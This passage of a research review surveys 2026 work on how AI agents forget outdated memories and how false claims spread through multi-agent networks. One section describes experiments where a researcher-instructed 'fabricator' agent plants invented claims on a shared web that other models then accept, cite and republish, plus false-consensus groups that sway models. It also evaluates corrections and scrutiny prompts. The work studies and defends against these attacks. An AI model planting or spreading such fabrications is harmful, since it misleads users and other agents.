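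A rule lasts longer if something reinforces it, though the formula doesn't specify how. *FSFM* (Gu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) uses a smooth version, e^(−λt), where λ is the decay rate and t is the time since the last reinforcement, so each reinforcement restores the record to full strength.

Age alone is a poor guide to whether a record is still true. A customer's allergy to penicillin will probably matter for decades, while a note about Friday's flight is useless by Saturday. A system with a single decay rate will delete the allergy too early or the flight note too late. The method in *Caching for the Future* (Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how quickly each kind of fact goes out of date. With one model, it scored 2.7 points higher than the memory system Mem0 on questions about events. The gains shrank with stronger models and turned into losses on fact-consolidation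 tasks, where later statements typically have to override earlier ones.

Decay may also leave the record in the store. The right query can still retrieve a record with a low weight, according to *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory.

Supersession depends on newer information rather than a memory's age. *Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (2026) describes a simple test of it that changes a fact and then checks the ten records the memory system retrieves. These must include the new fact and not the old one. If the fact has changed several times, only the latest version may appear.

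A memory can be outdated even when its provenance is correct. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) describes memories that still link correctly to their original source after a newer document has replaced that source. An agent that follows the link without looking for a later document will find support for the outdated memory.

### Condensing failures into rules

The method in *Let Them Sleep* condenses memories in a "sleep cycle", which runs every ten tasks and whenever the recent failure rate jumps. The software groups recent failures, writes one short rule for each group and deletes the records of those failures. For example, it might replace the records of several failed attempts to install a library with a rule to check the library's version first. The software applies a rule to a whole category of tasks if it holds in three contexts, and to all tasks if it holds in five.

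This should stop an agent from retrieving a failed attempt and trying it again. Without the method, such repeats made up about 6% of all attempts, and the method removed roughly 93% of them. Chauhan and colleagues compared the method with an ordinary memory in three tests.

| Test | Ordinary memory | With the method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated software issues solved | 40.0% | 49.1% | 9.1 points |
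| Consistency with facts that change over time | 80.6% | 92.5% | 11.9 points |
| Questions about long conversations | 65.2% | 72.8% | 7.6 points |

The agent also stored about 30% less. In the long conversations, for example, its memory levelled off at around 472 records, compared with 675 for the ordinary memory.

The software test was a simulation calibrated to the difficulty of 19,008 issues from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in software projects. Both its result and the finding that the method helped most on the hardest issues therefore depend partly on the simulation's assumptions.

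The second test covered 1,363 items from 12 conversational benchmarks and mostly concerned supersession. A language model that read the question before looking for conflicts scored 92.5%. A version with perfect information about which facts conflicted scored only 88.4%, because it deleted every document that contained an outdated value. A message such as "I've moved from Boston to Austin" contains the old city, so this version deleted the update too. Finding conflicts by keyword gave 79.5%, slightly worse than doing nothing.

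In the third test, the agent answered questions from LoCoMo, a benchmark of very long conversations. Removing the sleep cycle reduced accuracy more than removing any other part of the method. But on one conversation, in which 35% of the answers were wrong to begin with, the method ran 21 sleep cycles, deleted 43% of the store and scored 19.5 points lower than the ordinary memory.

Chauhan and colleagues attribute this to their assumption that a memory involved in a failure had caused it. When a task is hard, good memories are involved in many failures too. Deleting them can cause more failures, and a higher failure rate triggers more sleep cycles. Deleting memories by usefulness has a similar weakness when it scores every memory that an agent used in a failed task. A fairer rule would compare how often the agent fails at similar tasks with and without the memory.

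The method also did worse on datasets with questions about the past, because it had archived the old facts needed to answer them. If a memory will be used to answer questions like "Where did the customer live in January?", it should keep the Boston record and mark it as historical.

### What happens after many rewrites

Chauhan and colleagues think their results suggest that forgetting is useful for agents in general. The strongest evidence against relying on condensed memories comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*. They found that condensed lessons often helped an agent at first but became less useful as a language model kept rewriting them.

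In their clearest example, GPT-5.4 had solved 19 puzzles from ARC-AGI, a benchmark in which the solver works out a hidden rule from a few examples. The researchers then gave the model the correct solutions one at a time, and it revised its stored lessons after each. By the tenth round, it solved only about 53% of the same puzzles. When it instead condensed all the solutions together, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds.

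The fall from 100% is probably exaggerated, because the researchers chose puzzles that the model had already solved and some of those successes may have been lucky. A larger test on 33 puzzles gives a better idea of the effect. Averaged over ten runs, GPT-5.4 solved 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one pass through the material and 38.5% after ten. The choice of puzzles can't explain the decline from the first pass to the tenth.

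Newer models showed a similar pattern in a test where they managed their own memory. Each model ran a coding agent that could inspect, revise and delete anything in its memory store.

| Model | No memory | Best result | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Measuring the later decline from the best of several noisy results makes it look somewhat larger than it was. Still, only Claude Sonnet 5 performed better at the end than it had without memory.

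Zhang and colleagues identify three causes. The model groups tasks that only look alike, leaves out the conditions under which a lesson applies, or bases a lesson on several nearly identical cases. Agents that could choose whether to condense their records mostly kept the originals, and were about twice as accurate as agents that had to condense. Turning condensing off worked about as well as giving agents the choice. The researchers recommend keeping original records and condensing them only when there is a good reason, although they accept that a store can't grow forever.

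Keeping some of the original information also makes later corrections possible. In an example from *Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026), someone buys 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, for a total of $46. An agent miscalculates the cost of the pens as $27 and gets a total of $55. If its note contains only the total, the agent can't correct it when later told that the figure for the pens is wrong, because it has nothing to recalculate from. A note of the same length that lists the items would let it find the right answer.

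When Kwon gave eight models a note with only the wrong conclusion, four repeated it even after the correction, though they declined to answer when their memory was empty. The other four usually declined in both cases, but when the software required an answer, they gave the wrong value 72% to 100% of the time.

Telling the note-writing model to keep the source and drop the conclusion restored the right answer in 49% to 88% of cases with a weak model and in up to 100% with a strong one. This works only when the source is short and easy to identify. A summary of a hundred-page contract can't contain everything someone might later need to correct.

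### False drops and false keeps

Any rule for removing outdated facts will sometimes delete a memory that is still valid (a false drop) and sometimes keep one that is not (a false keep). Vinayaka (2026), in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, measured the harm each mistake does.

The test set contained 530 synthetic questions, each with about ten stored statements. In a typical case, the user says "I live in Boston" in January and "I moved to Austin" in February, and the question is where the user lives. Some facts expired, some changed and then changed back, and some questions were about the past. GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude Sonnet 5 answered the questions separately.

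Each statement had a label showing whether it was still valid. Under the deletion policy, the software left out statements labelled superseded or expired. Otherwise it gave the model all the statements without labels. Vinayaka then randomly changed between 0% and 50% of the labels on a set of 204 questions.

With perfect labels, deletion raised accuracy by 19 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and Haiku and by 23 for Sonnet. With the worst labels, it lowered accuracy by about 18 points for all three. Deletion stopped helping when label accuracy fell to about 76% for GPT-4o-mini, 67% for Haiku and 69% for Sonnet.

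These figures are not safe thresholds for a real system, because the effect of labelling errors depends on which labels are wrong. A simple rule that ordered statements by date labelled 81% of them correctly, but deleting statements based on those labels gave GPT-4o-mini no gain. The rule ignored repeated statements, so if a user moved from Boston to Austin and back, it treated the second mention of Boston as a duplicate and kept Austin as the current city.

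To compare the two mistakes, Vinayaka introduced only one kind at a time with Haiku. At an error rate of 20%, deletion still raised accuracy by 18.0 points when all the errors were false keeps, but by only 4.7 points when they were false drops. At 40%, deletion raised accuracy by 10.7 points with false keeps but lowered it by 3.3 points with false drops.

A false keep leaves both cities in the prompt, and the model can often work out that the move to Austin came later. After a false drop, Austin may be missing, so the model has to answer "Boston" or give no answer. The software in this experiment only left statements out of a prompt, so they were still in the store for the next question. Deleting them from the store would have made the mistake permanent.

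How certain the software should be before it deletes a record depends on the relative harm of deleting or keeping one by mistake. If wrongly deleting a record does three times as much harm as wrongly keeping one, the software should delete only records that are more than 75% likely to be out of date.

Keeping every statement and adding the labels raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 15.7 points over plain, unlabelled statements when the labels were correct. The worst labels lowered accuracy by 11.8 points, even though the right answer was always in the prompt. A label that calls the Austin statement superseded can lead the model to ignore it. Plain statements are safer if nobody has tested the labels.

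A small calibration test can show which policy suits a particular system. Vinayaka used 102 questions with known answers to compare deleting memories with keeping them all at each level of label errors, then applied the better policy to 102 other questions. The table shows the results on the second set, all with GPT-4o-mini.

| Labels changed | Always delete | Never delete | Policy chosen by the calibration test |
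|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 79.4% | 56.9% | Delete |
| 10% | 72.5% | 56.9% | Delete |
| 20% | 70.6% | 56.9% | Delete |
| 30% | 60.8% | 56.9% | Keep |
| 40% | 54.9% | 56.9% | Keep |
| 50% | 46.1% | 56.9% | Keep |
| Average | 64.1% | 56.9% | 65.5% |

The calibration test led to the wrong choice at 30%, where deletion would have been slightly better. Picking the best policy every time would have given 66.2%. The average gain over always deleting is only 1.4 points, but the test prevented a loss of nearly 11 points where the labels were worst. The test requires questions with known answers that resemble the system's real work, and someone would have to repeat it if the quality of the labels changed.

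The evidence is weaker outside these synthetic questions. On a published benchmark, deletion helped after Vinayaka adjusted the instructions using the test questions. On 100 fresh questions, the gain was 3 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

### Copies that survive deletion

Suppose the software correctly deletes the note that the customer lives in Boston. A summary may still describe the customer as a New Englander, a stored rule may still send parcels to the Boston warehouse, and another agent's notes may still contain the address.

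According to a survey by Ding and colleagues, most systems treat an update as a change to one record and don't re-examine what they derived from it. Of the 435 works in the survey, 269 deal with retrieving stored information, 66 with forgetting it and only 27 with rollback. The survey also cites a benchmark on which memory systems scored 3% on questions where a change should alter another fact, and 1% on questions where it should leave the answer unknown. *MEME* (2026), which tests these two skills, found that most systems had stored both the change and the rule linking the two facts, but either failed to retrieve the change or didn't use it in the answer.

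*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) presents a system called DeLLM that keeps dependency records for this purpose. In one example, a user tells a chatbot "I live in Paris" and later wants it to forget this. Deleting that message and the chatbot's acknowledgement isn't enough, because two later replies still reveal the location.

Whenever the model writes a message, DeLLM records which earlier messages were in the prompt. To delete a message, DeLLM uses these records to also delete every later message whose prompt included it, directly or through other messages. A message in the prompt doesn't always influence the reply, so this removes some harmless text. If every prompt included the previous exchange, deleting one early message would delete the rest of the conversation. DeLLM therefore retrieves at most five relevant messages for each prompt.

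Ohrimenko tested this on 100 invented people, each with ten personal facts, using GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5-nano. When the user asked an ordinary system to forget a fact, the models still answered questions about it correctly 96% and 98.5% of the time, respectively. With DeLLM, both did so 2.5% of the time, close to the rate for a model with no memory. Accuracy on the other facts stayed at 100%.

Deleting every message with a similar meaning worked much worse. In a smaller test with 20 of these people, the model still answered 9% of questions about the deleted facts correctly, and its accuracy on the remaining facts fell to 86%. Matching DeLLM's deletion rate cut accuracy on the remaining facts to 26%.

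DeLLM doesn't link a user's separate statements, so "I usually run next to the Seine" could survive the deletion of "I live in Paris". Ohrimenko suggests recording which messages each summary used and, after a deletion, rewriting the summary from the remaining messages. This is possible only if those messages still exist. The sleep cycle in *Let Them Sleep* deletes the records behind each rule, so if a record later turns out to be false, the software may have to either keep a doubtful rule or delete it.

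*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) extends dependency records to summaries, saved tool results and learned skills. When a source changes, the software first withdraws everything derived from it. The software then rebuilds what it can from valid sources and puts each rebuilt item back into use only after it passes a set of checks.

Six existing memory systems left 70% to 94% of the affected items available after a source changed, and at least 92% of the later actions that the researchers traced used invalid information. With complete dependency records, *MEMOREPAIR* reduced both figures to zero. This follows from its design, which withdraws everything the recorded links lead to. It rebuilt only 5% to 45% of the items it considered repairable, depending on the test and the type of change, and the rest stayed withdrawn.

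As in the tests by Kumar and colleagues, missing links quickly weakened this protection. Removing 1% of the links left 17.7% of the affected items available, and removing 5% left 61.8% available.

Withdrawing every belief that depends on an outdated one can also wrongly remove beliefs that have other support. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans a meeting for Friday afternoon because the user is free then. When the user mentions a flight that afternoon, the agent should withdraw both the note about being free and the plan. The paper's software has a language model judge whether each dependent belief would still hold without the outdated one. The software withdraws beliefs that clearly depend on the outdated one and have no other current support, and marks less certain cases as uncertain.

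The method identified the affected beliefs better than the researchers' version of an existing method on 50 cases that they wrote themselves. Its score, which combines precision and recall, was 6.9 points higher when the affected belief was one step away and 26.0 points higher when it was at least three steps away. The lead on longer chains is encouraging, but 50 cases are few, and the researchers who designed the method also decided which answers were right.

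These experiments traced dependencies within the memory of a single agent or assistant. In a group, one agent's notes may be based on a message from another agent, so the dependency records would have to include messages between agents as well as each agent's memory.

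## Fact-checkers and corrections in simulated societies and agent swarms

Deleting a false claim from an agent's memory does little good if the agent finds the same claim again in a message or a web search. This becomes more likely in larger groups, where a claim can be in many agents' notes and on many web pages at once. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, tested warnings and corrections in small networks of this kind. (This is not the Yu who studied AI-written web pages.)

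A case in China helped motivate the study. Paid services published promotional articles about a smart wristband that did not exist, and several AI assistants then recommended it as a top choice.

### A network with a shared web

Most runs had six agents, all using the same model. One, the fabricator, had instructions to promote a false claim. The other five, which the paper calls honest, had no instructions to favour either side.

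The fabricator acts first. It searches a simulated web that contains only genuine background pages, sends a message supporting the claim and publishes an article about it. Ten rounds follow. In each round, an honest agent does four things:

1. It searches the web, using the claim as its query, and reads excerpts from the top three results.
2. It considers these along with its neighbours' messages and its own memory, then accepts the claim, rejects it or says it is uncertain. Its neighbours receive this verdict and a short explanation.
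3. It rewrites its private memory, in at most 300 words.
4. If it accepted the claim, it publishes an article supporting it, which any agent can find from the next round on.

The researchers wrote 540 false claims, each stating that an invented person or thing belongs to a larger group. One claim is that the K-pop group IVE added a seventh member named Sohwa in 2024. The claims cover eight subjects and range from highly plausible to impossible. None of the 1,618 background pages mentions the invented people or things.

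The agents exchanged messages in one of three networks. In the first, every agent was linked to every other. The second was a branching tree with the fabricator at the top, and the third was two communities with the fabricator in one of them. In all three networks, every agent could search the whole web.

### How far the claims spread

When a model saw only the claim, with no messages or search results, it accepted at most 9.1% of the claims. After ten rounds in a network, between 33.7% and 96.0% of the honest agents accepted them, depending on the model and the network.

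The table shows results for networks in which all agents were linked. For the last column, the fabricator always ran Qwen3-8B, a small model, and the sample was 100 claims.

| Honest agents' model | Asked alone | Fabricator with the same model | Fabricator with Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 96.0% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 91.9% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.2% | 91.6% | 92.2% |
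| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | 87.7% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% | 84.4% | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.0% | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.1% | 64.7% | 81.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.6% | 52.3% | 30.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.6% | 47.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.2% | 34.0% | 17.6% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that larger models are not consistently harder to mislead. This is true within the Qwen family, but when the fabricator runs the same model as the honest agents, the result depends both on how easily the model is fooled and on how well it fools others. Claude Opus 5 accepted nearly half of the claims when another copy promoted them, but only a tenth when Qwen3-8B did. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 also resisted the small model much better than they resisted copies of themselves. Strong models may therefore be fairly good at rejecting crude fabrications but still vulnerable to ones as persuasive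 as their own.

The shape of the network made little difference for most models, although acceptance by Claude Opus 5 fell from 47.2% in the fully linked network to 33.7% in the two communities. Cutting message links could not have much effect here, because all the agents still read each other's articles.

Most of the influence came from the articles. Qwen3-8B agents that could only search the web accepted 85.0% of the claims, about the same as agents that also had messages and memory. Agents that could only exchange messages accepted 27.5%, and agents with only their own memory accepted 6.6%.

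In a separate test, Qwen3-8B read ten search results, one of them fabricated, and answered once. It accepted the fabricated claim 88.1% of the time. The other nine pages were genuine but did not mention the invented person or product, so they did not contradict the claim.

### Agents that cite each other

The network also allowed circular grounding, since one agent's article could become another agent's evidence. In one run with GPT-5.5, the fabricator promoted a nonexistent wristband called the Xiaomi Smart Band Rowan. In the first round, an honest agent found the fabricator's article and two genuine pages about other Xiaomi wristbands. It answered that it was uncertain, because only one source mentioned the Rowan.

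In the next round, all three of its search results were about the Rowan. One was by the fabricator and the other two were by honest agents that had already accepted the claim, so all three went back to the same fabrication. The agent now accepted the claim too and published its own article.

Across all the claims, however, this kind of republishing had little effect on Qwen3-8B. Acceptance was 84.4% when honest agents published articles supporting claims they had accepted, and 83.1% when they published nothing. Qwen3-8B usually believed the fabricator's own article, so further articles could not add much. They may matter more for a model like GPT-5.5, which was more hesitant at first, but the researchers did not test this.

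### After the fabricator leaves

In another test, the researchers removed the fabricator at round 5 but left its articles on the web and kept the honest agents' memories intact. Five rounds later, acceptance had changed by no more than 0.8 percentage points at any level of plausibility, for either Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B. Keeping the fabricator active would have added at most 2.6 points.

This is good evidence that a claim can persist after its source is removed, at least with these two small models. Because the researchers left both the articles and the memories in place, the result doesn't show which of them preserved the claim. The earlier test of separate channels suggests it was mainly the articles.

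An agent that accepts a claim when asked about it directly may not rely on it later. To test whether the honest agents would, Yu and colleagues asked them for three recommendations after the discussion, such as which members of IVE to follow. On the 260 claims that suited such a question, Qwen3-32B named the invented person or thing 75.8% of the time, GPT-5.5 35.5% and Claude Opus 5 15.3%. Letting the agents search again lowered the rate by only 1.6 to 5.4 percentage points, presumably because the false articles were still there.

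Larger groups did not do much better. In groups of ten agents, the largest in the study, acceptance was 83.4% with one fabricator and nine honest agents, and 89.4% with five of each.

### Warnings and corrections

The researchers then tried four measures, two in place from the beginning and two introduced after round 5. The fabricator had stopped by then in every case. All these runs used one fabricator and five honest agents in a fully linked network, and every agent ran Qwen3-8B.

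| Measure | In place | Agents that accepted | Claims accepted by all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Reminder to judge independently | From the start | 79.7% | 76.3% |
| "Official source" label on genuine pages | From the start | 83.4% | 80.0% |
| Refutation article | After round 5 | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| Correction sent to every agent | After round 5 | 27.8% | 10.9% |

The reminder was a one-sentence instruction to agents to form their own judgment and assess other sources before relying on them. An agent that followed it would still have found nothing against the claim. The official labels made the genuine pages look more trustworthy, but those pages contained nothing about the invented person or product, so they gave agents no evidence against the claim either.

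The two corrections did much better because they addressed the claim itself. For the first, a model from outside the experiment wrote an article explaining why the claim was unsupported, and the researchers added it to the web. Agents still had to find it through searches that returned only three results each, and by then the fabricator had written five articles and the honest agents could have written up to 25.

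For the second, the platform notified every honest agent that a review had found the claim to be false. The notice did not depend on a search and gave a clear verdict, which probably explains most of its advantage over the article, although its official wording may have helped too. If the wording did help, a mistaken notice might be just as persuasive as a correct one.

Without a correction, the five honest agents nearly always reached the same verdict, as the last column of the table shows. They ran the same model and searched for the same sentence, so they usually saw the same pages, and using five agents added little independent checking. After the notice, 27.8% of agents still accepted the claim, but all five did so for only 10.9% of claims. Groups therefore split more often, which would at least give a person or another agent a sign that something was wrong.

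The notice left the false articles and the agents' memories of them in place. Removing both might have lowered acceptance further, but the study did not test this.

It also does not separate the effect of a measure's content from that of its timing, because both general warnings came early and both specific corrections came late. A specific warning before the claim had spread might have worked even better. But someone has to know that a claim is false before they can refute it, whereas a general warning can cover claims that nobody has checked.

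A larger gap is that every claim in the study was false, so an agent that rejected everything would have scored perfectly, even though it could never learn about a real new product. The results show how well each measure stopped false claims but not how many true ones it would have stopped.

### Resisting a group without ignoring it

Xu, An and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, did test what happened when the other agents were right. (This Xu is not the first author of the VERIMAP study.) Their title refers to the Mandela effect, a false memory that many people share, named after the mistaken belief that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s.

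The researchers gave 13 models 4,838 multiple-choice questions. Each model first answered alone. It then read a conversation in which other agents all argued for the same wrong answer, and answered again. In some versions these agents simply agreed with each other. In others they played five roles: one proposed the wrong answer, one invented supporting details, one agreed, one posed as an expert, and one expressed doubt before giving in.

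The model answered either straight away or later, from a summary of the conversation. Xu and colleagues then measured what share of its originally correct answers had become wrong.

When the other agents simply agreed with each other, GPT-5 lost 27.4% of its correct answers when it answered immediately but only 3.0% when it answered from the summary. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the figures were 53.3% and 49.4%. Llama-3.1-8B did worse with the summary, losing 85.1% instead of 61.7%. Condensing a conversation into memory can therefore remove a false claim or make it persist, depending on the model.

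Some of the figures for the five-role groups can't be right. GPT-5 supposedly lost only 1.7% of its correct answers when it answered from a summary, yet its error rate rose from 17.6% to 39.3%. That loss could have raised the error rate to no more than about 19%. Several other models have similar conflicts in the same column, so the results for immediate answers are safer to use.

### Two kinds of instructions

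The paper's two sets of instructions tell the agent how to treat what it has heard, but neither deletes or corrects a memory. With "cognitive anchoring", the agent first settles on an answer from its own knowledge and has to justify any departure from it. With "source scrutiny", it examines how the other agents are trying to persuade it and treats an unnaturally neat consensus as a warning sign.

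Cognitive anchoring and source scrutiny both worked well for GPT-4o. Without either, the model immediately lost 56.0% of its correct answers against a group with five roles. It lost 17.0% with cognitive anchoring and 25.2% with source scrutiny.

The reminder in the study by Yu and colleagues lowered acceptance by less than 5 points, perhaps partly because it was much shorter. The more important difference is probably that GPT-4o had already answered these questions correctly, so it could return to its earlier answers. An agent that reads about an invented wristband has no correct answer to return to. General advice to think independently may therefore protect existing knowledge but help little with new claims, which make up most of what agents in a working group exchange.

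Xu and colleagues also trained a model to resist false groups. Llama-3.1-8B had lost 99.5% of its correct answers to a group with five roles. After training on examples of successful resistance, it lost 18.2%.

However, this version had learned to distrust other agents in general. It changed 38.5% of its correct answers to wrong ones even when all the other agents gave the correct answer. Adding examples in which the other agents were right largely fixed this. The model then changed 21.5% of its correct answers when the other agents were wrong and 1.1% when they were right. A developer who measured only resistance to false claims would have chosen the first version, which was slightly better on that measure but much worse when the other agents were right.

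Group size also had an unexpected effect. With GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, groups with assigned roles were most persuasive at six agents. With nine or more, the models made fewer errors than when they answered alone. Xu and colleagues think that the large, coordinated groups looked suspicious. Whatever the reason, it is unwise to assume that an effect seen in a group of six will grow as agents are added.

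### Trust and peer review in Anthropic's swarms

Anthropic's tests with the lying scout and the scattered facts point to the same trade-off, but Anthropic did not make any model more sceptical and measure the effect on both tests. Mythos 5 did best on both, so a more capable model can improve at both. The training experiment with Llama is more direct evidence that greater resistance can lead an agent to reject correct information.

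Anthropic suggests that trust should depend on the source and the situation, as it does in courts or markets, where reputation matters but a lone witness can still be heard. Anthropic did not test such a system for agents.

It did use peer review in a much larger group, giving 45 agents the same instructions to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each submission was valid and new.

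The swarm running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, about 100,000 per flaw. Agents that worked alone on assigned parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, about 310,000 per flaw. But roughly half of the swarm's findings were outside the main directories that the lone agents had to search. Within those directories, both seemed about equally efficient. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so using both would be better than choosing one.

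None of this shows how much the reviewers or the arbiter contributed, because Anthropic did not report results for a swarm without them or how many false findings they rejected. The task was also fairly forgiving, because an agent that missed a flaw did not spoil other agents' work.

A second experiment made the agents depend on one another more. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. The 80 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared code, and the 80 running Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but both groups merged few of them. Many conflicted with other changes, and the agents abandoned them.

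Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. This should also limit the spread of errors, but it removes much of the collaboration. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and a good deal of shared work. The games were bad in every version, and Anthropic did not compare different kinds of review.

Peer review in such a swarm is also limited, like any review by copies of the same model, because the agents may well overlook the same things. Their similarity showed in an early version of the game experiment, where 18 of 30 agents independently named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop".

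### Fact-checkers among simulated users

The agents in these experiments were meant to be right. In other research, agents simulate human users of social media and are meant to behave as people would. A gullible agent is not necessarily a fault there, since many people believe false posts too. Researchers designed these simulations to test moderation policies for people, so the results are only indirect evidence about groups of working agents.

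*MOSAIC*, by Liu, Le and colleagues (2025), is a simulated social network in which agents with detailed personas can like, share and flag posts. Each simulation started with 50 agents and ran for 40 steps. The researchers compared community fact-checking by the agents themselves, third-party fact-checking by a separate checker, and a combination of the two.

With GPT-4o agents, giving the third-party checker access to web search raised its recall from 63.6% to 100%, so it flagged every false post. But its precision stayed near 22%, so it flagged about three and a half true posts for each false one. For every 100 false posts on the network, web search would increase the number of true posts flagged from about 225 to about 355.

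Perfect recall is also weak evidence of a good checker, because a checker that flagged every post would achieve it too. The search evidently led the checker to flag more posts without making it better at telling true posts from false ones.

Liu and colleagues conclude that moderation reduced the spread of misinformation. Their figures support this less clearly when spread is measured as the fraction of all engagement, such as likes and shares, that went to false posts.

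| Agents | No fact-checking | Third-party checker |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.3% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o, checker without web search | 3.4% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o, checker with web search | 3.4% | 7.4% |
| Claude | 3.3% | 2.5% |

The share of engagement that went to false posts fell only with Claude. It roughly doubled with DeepSeek-V3, and with GPT-4o it was highest when the checker caught every false post. One possible reason is that flags come after many agents have already shared a post, which recall doesn't take into account. Wrongly flagging true posts could also reduce engagement with them and so raise the share that goes to false ones. But these shares are small, and a single popular post could change them considerably, so they are not good evidence that fact-checking made matters worse. They do show that a checker's recall is a poor guide to how far misinformation spreads.

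Other simulations of human users found better results for some measures. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes work in which accuracy labels and blocking influential accounts reduced misinformation, but encouraging comments did not.

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice* (2025), a study of emergency planning, describes software with a moderated mode that puts a misinformation warning in front of the messages agents pass on. This can show how agents react to a warning, but a real platform would first have to work out which messages needed one.

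### Simulations with a thousand or more agents

Two well-known simulations have included more than a thousand agents, but their largest runs did not test a fact-checker or a correction. The results above come from groups of 6 to about 50 agents, except for the game experiment, which had up to 80 agents but did not compare safeguards.

*OASIS* (2024) simulates users of X and Reddit with Llama 3 8B, a small and now outdated model. In its largest experiment, 196 influential accounts and one million ordinary ones saw four true news stories and an invented version of each. The agents wrote 733,824 posts over 60 steps. On all four topics, more posts related to the false story than to the true one.

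This does not necessarily mean that more agents believed the false stories. The software counted a post as related if it used similar words, so a post disputing the story could also count.

A smaller experiment in *OASIS* comes closer to testing a safeguard. The researchers showed agents posts containing false statements, and each post started with one like, one dislike or neither. With 100 agents, the starting vote made no clear difference. With 10,000, agents disagreed more with the false posts, and most strongly when a post had started with a dislike.

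A dislike is like a crude warning label, so this suggests that a small signal can set off a wider correction in a large population. But the agents may have been following the vote instead of judging the post. In another test, they also followed an initial dislike on ordinary comments, whereas human users had tended to give such comments more likes. A mistaken dislike on a true post might therefore spread in the same way. This difference from human behaviour is also a reason not to apply the results directly to real social media.

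Running a language model for every agent is expensive, which limits what researchers can test in large simulations. *RumorSphere* (2025) simulates the spread of rumours among up to a million agents by using language models for only some of them, while the rest follow simpler rules. This makes it practical to study rumours in a large population, but if researchers tested a correction this way, some of the agents it reached would be unable to read it.

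*Project Sid* (2024) placed from 10 to more than 1,000 agents in the video game Minecraft, where they took on specialised roles, followed collective rules and spread cultural and religious ideas. The paper describes how an agent's own mistake can pass to another agent. If an agent named Bob asks another, Abby, for a pickaxe, the part of Abby's software that handles conversation may agree while the part that handles actions sends her exploring. Bob may then try to mine with a pickaxe he doesn't have.

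The agents had a module that compared what they expected an action to do with what happened in the game. This is a form of grounding, with the state of the game as the outside source. The module helped individual agents collect a wider range of items. However, the researchers tested it on 25 agents that started too far apart to interact, so they could not learn whether it would stop one agent's mistake from misleading another.

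## The compute cost of checking

Every check uses tokens and time that agents could have spent on the task. It may also block true claims or leave gaps in the result. These drawbacks can grow much faster than the benefits. For example, the strictest setting of the claim graph nearly tripled token use but produced only a few more usable results.

Token counts also don't reliably predict delay. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) describes a competition for agents that manage industrial equipment. Multi-agent tasks took an average of 203 seconds and 63,000 tokens, while single-agent work-order tasks took 145 seconds and 244,000 tokens. The tasks differed, so this doesn't show that groups are slower, but it shows why developers should measure time separately. A check that the next agent must wait for adds its whole running time to the task, whereas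 several checks that run at once add only as much time as the slowest one.

### When a check pays for itself

Suppose agents exchange 1,000 claims, of which 2% are false. A checker that catches 90% of the false claims and wrongly flags 5% of the true ones stops 18 false claims and 49 true ones. Only 27% of the flagged claims are false, which is close to the 22% precision of the fact-checker in MOSAIC.

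The checker flags so many true claims because they far outnumber the false ones. If 20% of the claims were false, it would stop 180 false claims and 40 true ones, and its precision would be 82%. Many experiments plant an error in every run, which can make a checker look much better than it would in a system with few errors.

Whether the check is worthwhile also depends on what each mistake costs. Let q be the share of claims that are false, c the share of those that the checker catches, and f the share of true claims that it wrongly flags. H is the harm that a false claim does if it gets through, B is the loss from blocking a true one, and K is the cost of checking one claim. The check pays for itself when

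q × c × H > K + (1 − q) × f × B.

With the numbers above, this becomes 0.018 × H > K + 0.049 × B. Even if checking took no compute, a false claim would have to do more than 2.7 times as much harm as blocking a true one for checking to be worthwhile.

A check can become more or less worthwhile when more agents would copy the claim. Suppose H is $4, B is $1 and K is 10 cents. If one agent reads each claim, the check prevents an average of 7.2 cents of harm per claim but costs 14.9 cents, including 4.9 cents from blocked true claims. With ten readers, it prevents 72 cents of harm and costs 59 cents, because a gate has to check the claim only once before it spreads. The check becomes worthwhile at five readers. But if H is only $2, the check loses money with one reader and loses more with ten, because all ten miss the true claims it blocks.

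However, the harm from a false claim may grow faster than the loss from blocking a true one. Agents may draw further conclusions from a false claim, and someone then has to find and correct those conclusions, while agents that miss a true claim may find it elsewhere. If ten readers raise the harm from $2 to $20 but leave the loss from blocking at $1, the check prevents 36 cents of harm at a cost of about 15 cents.

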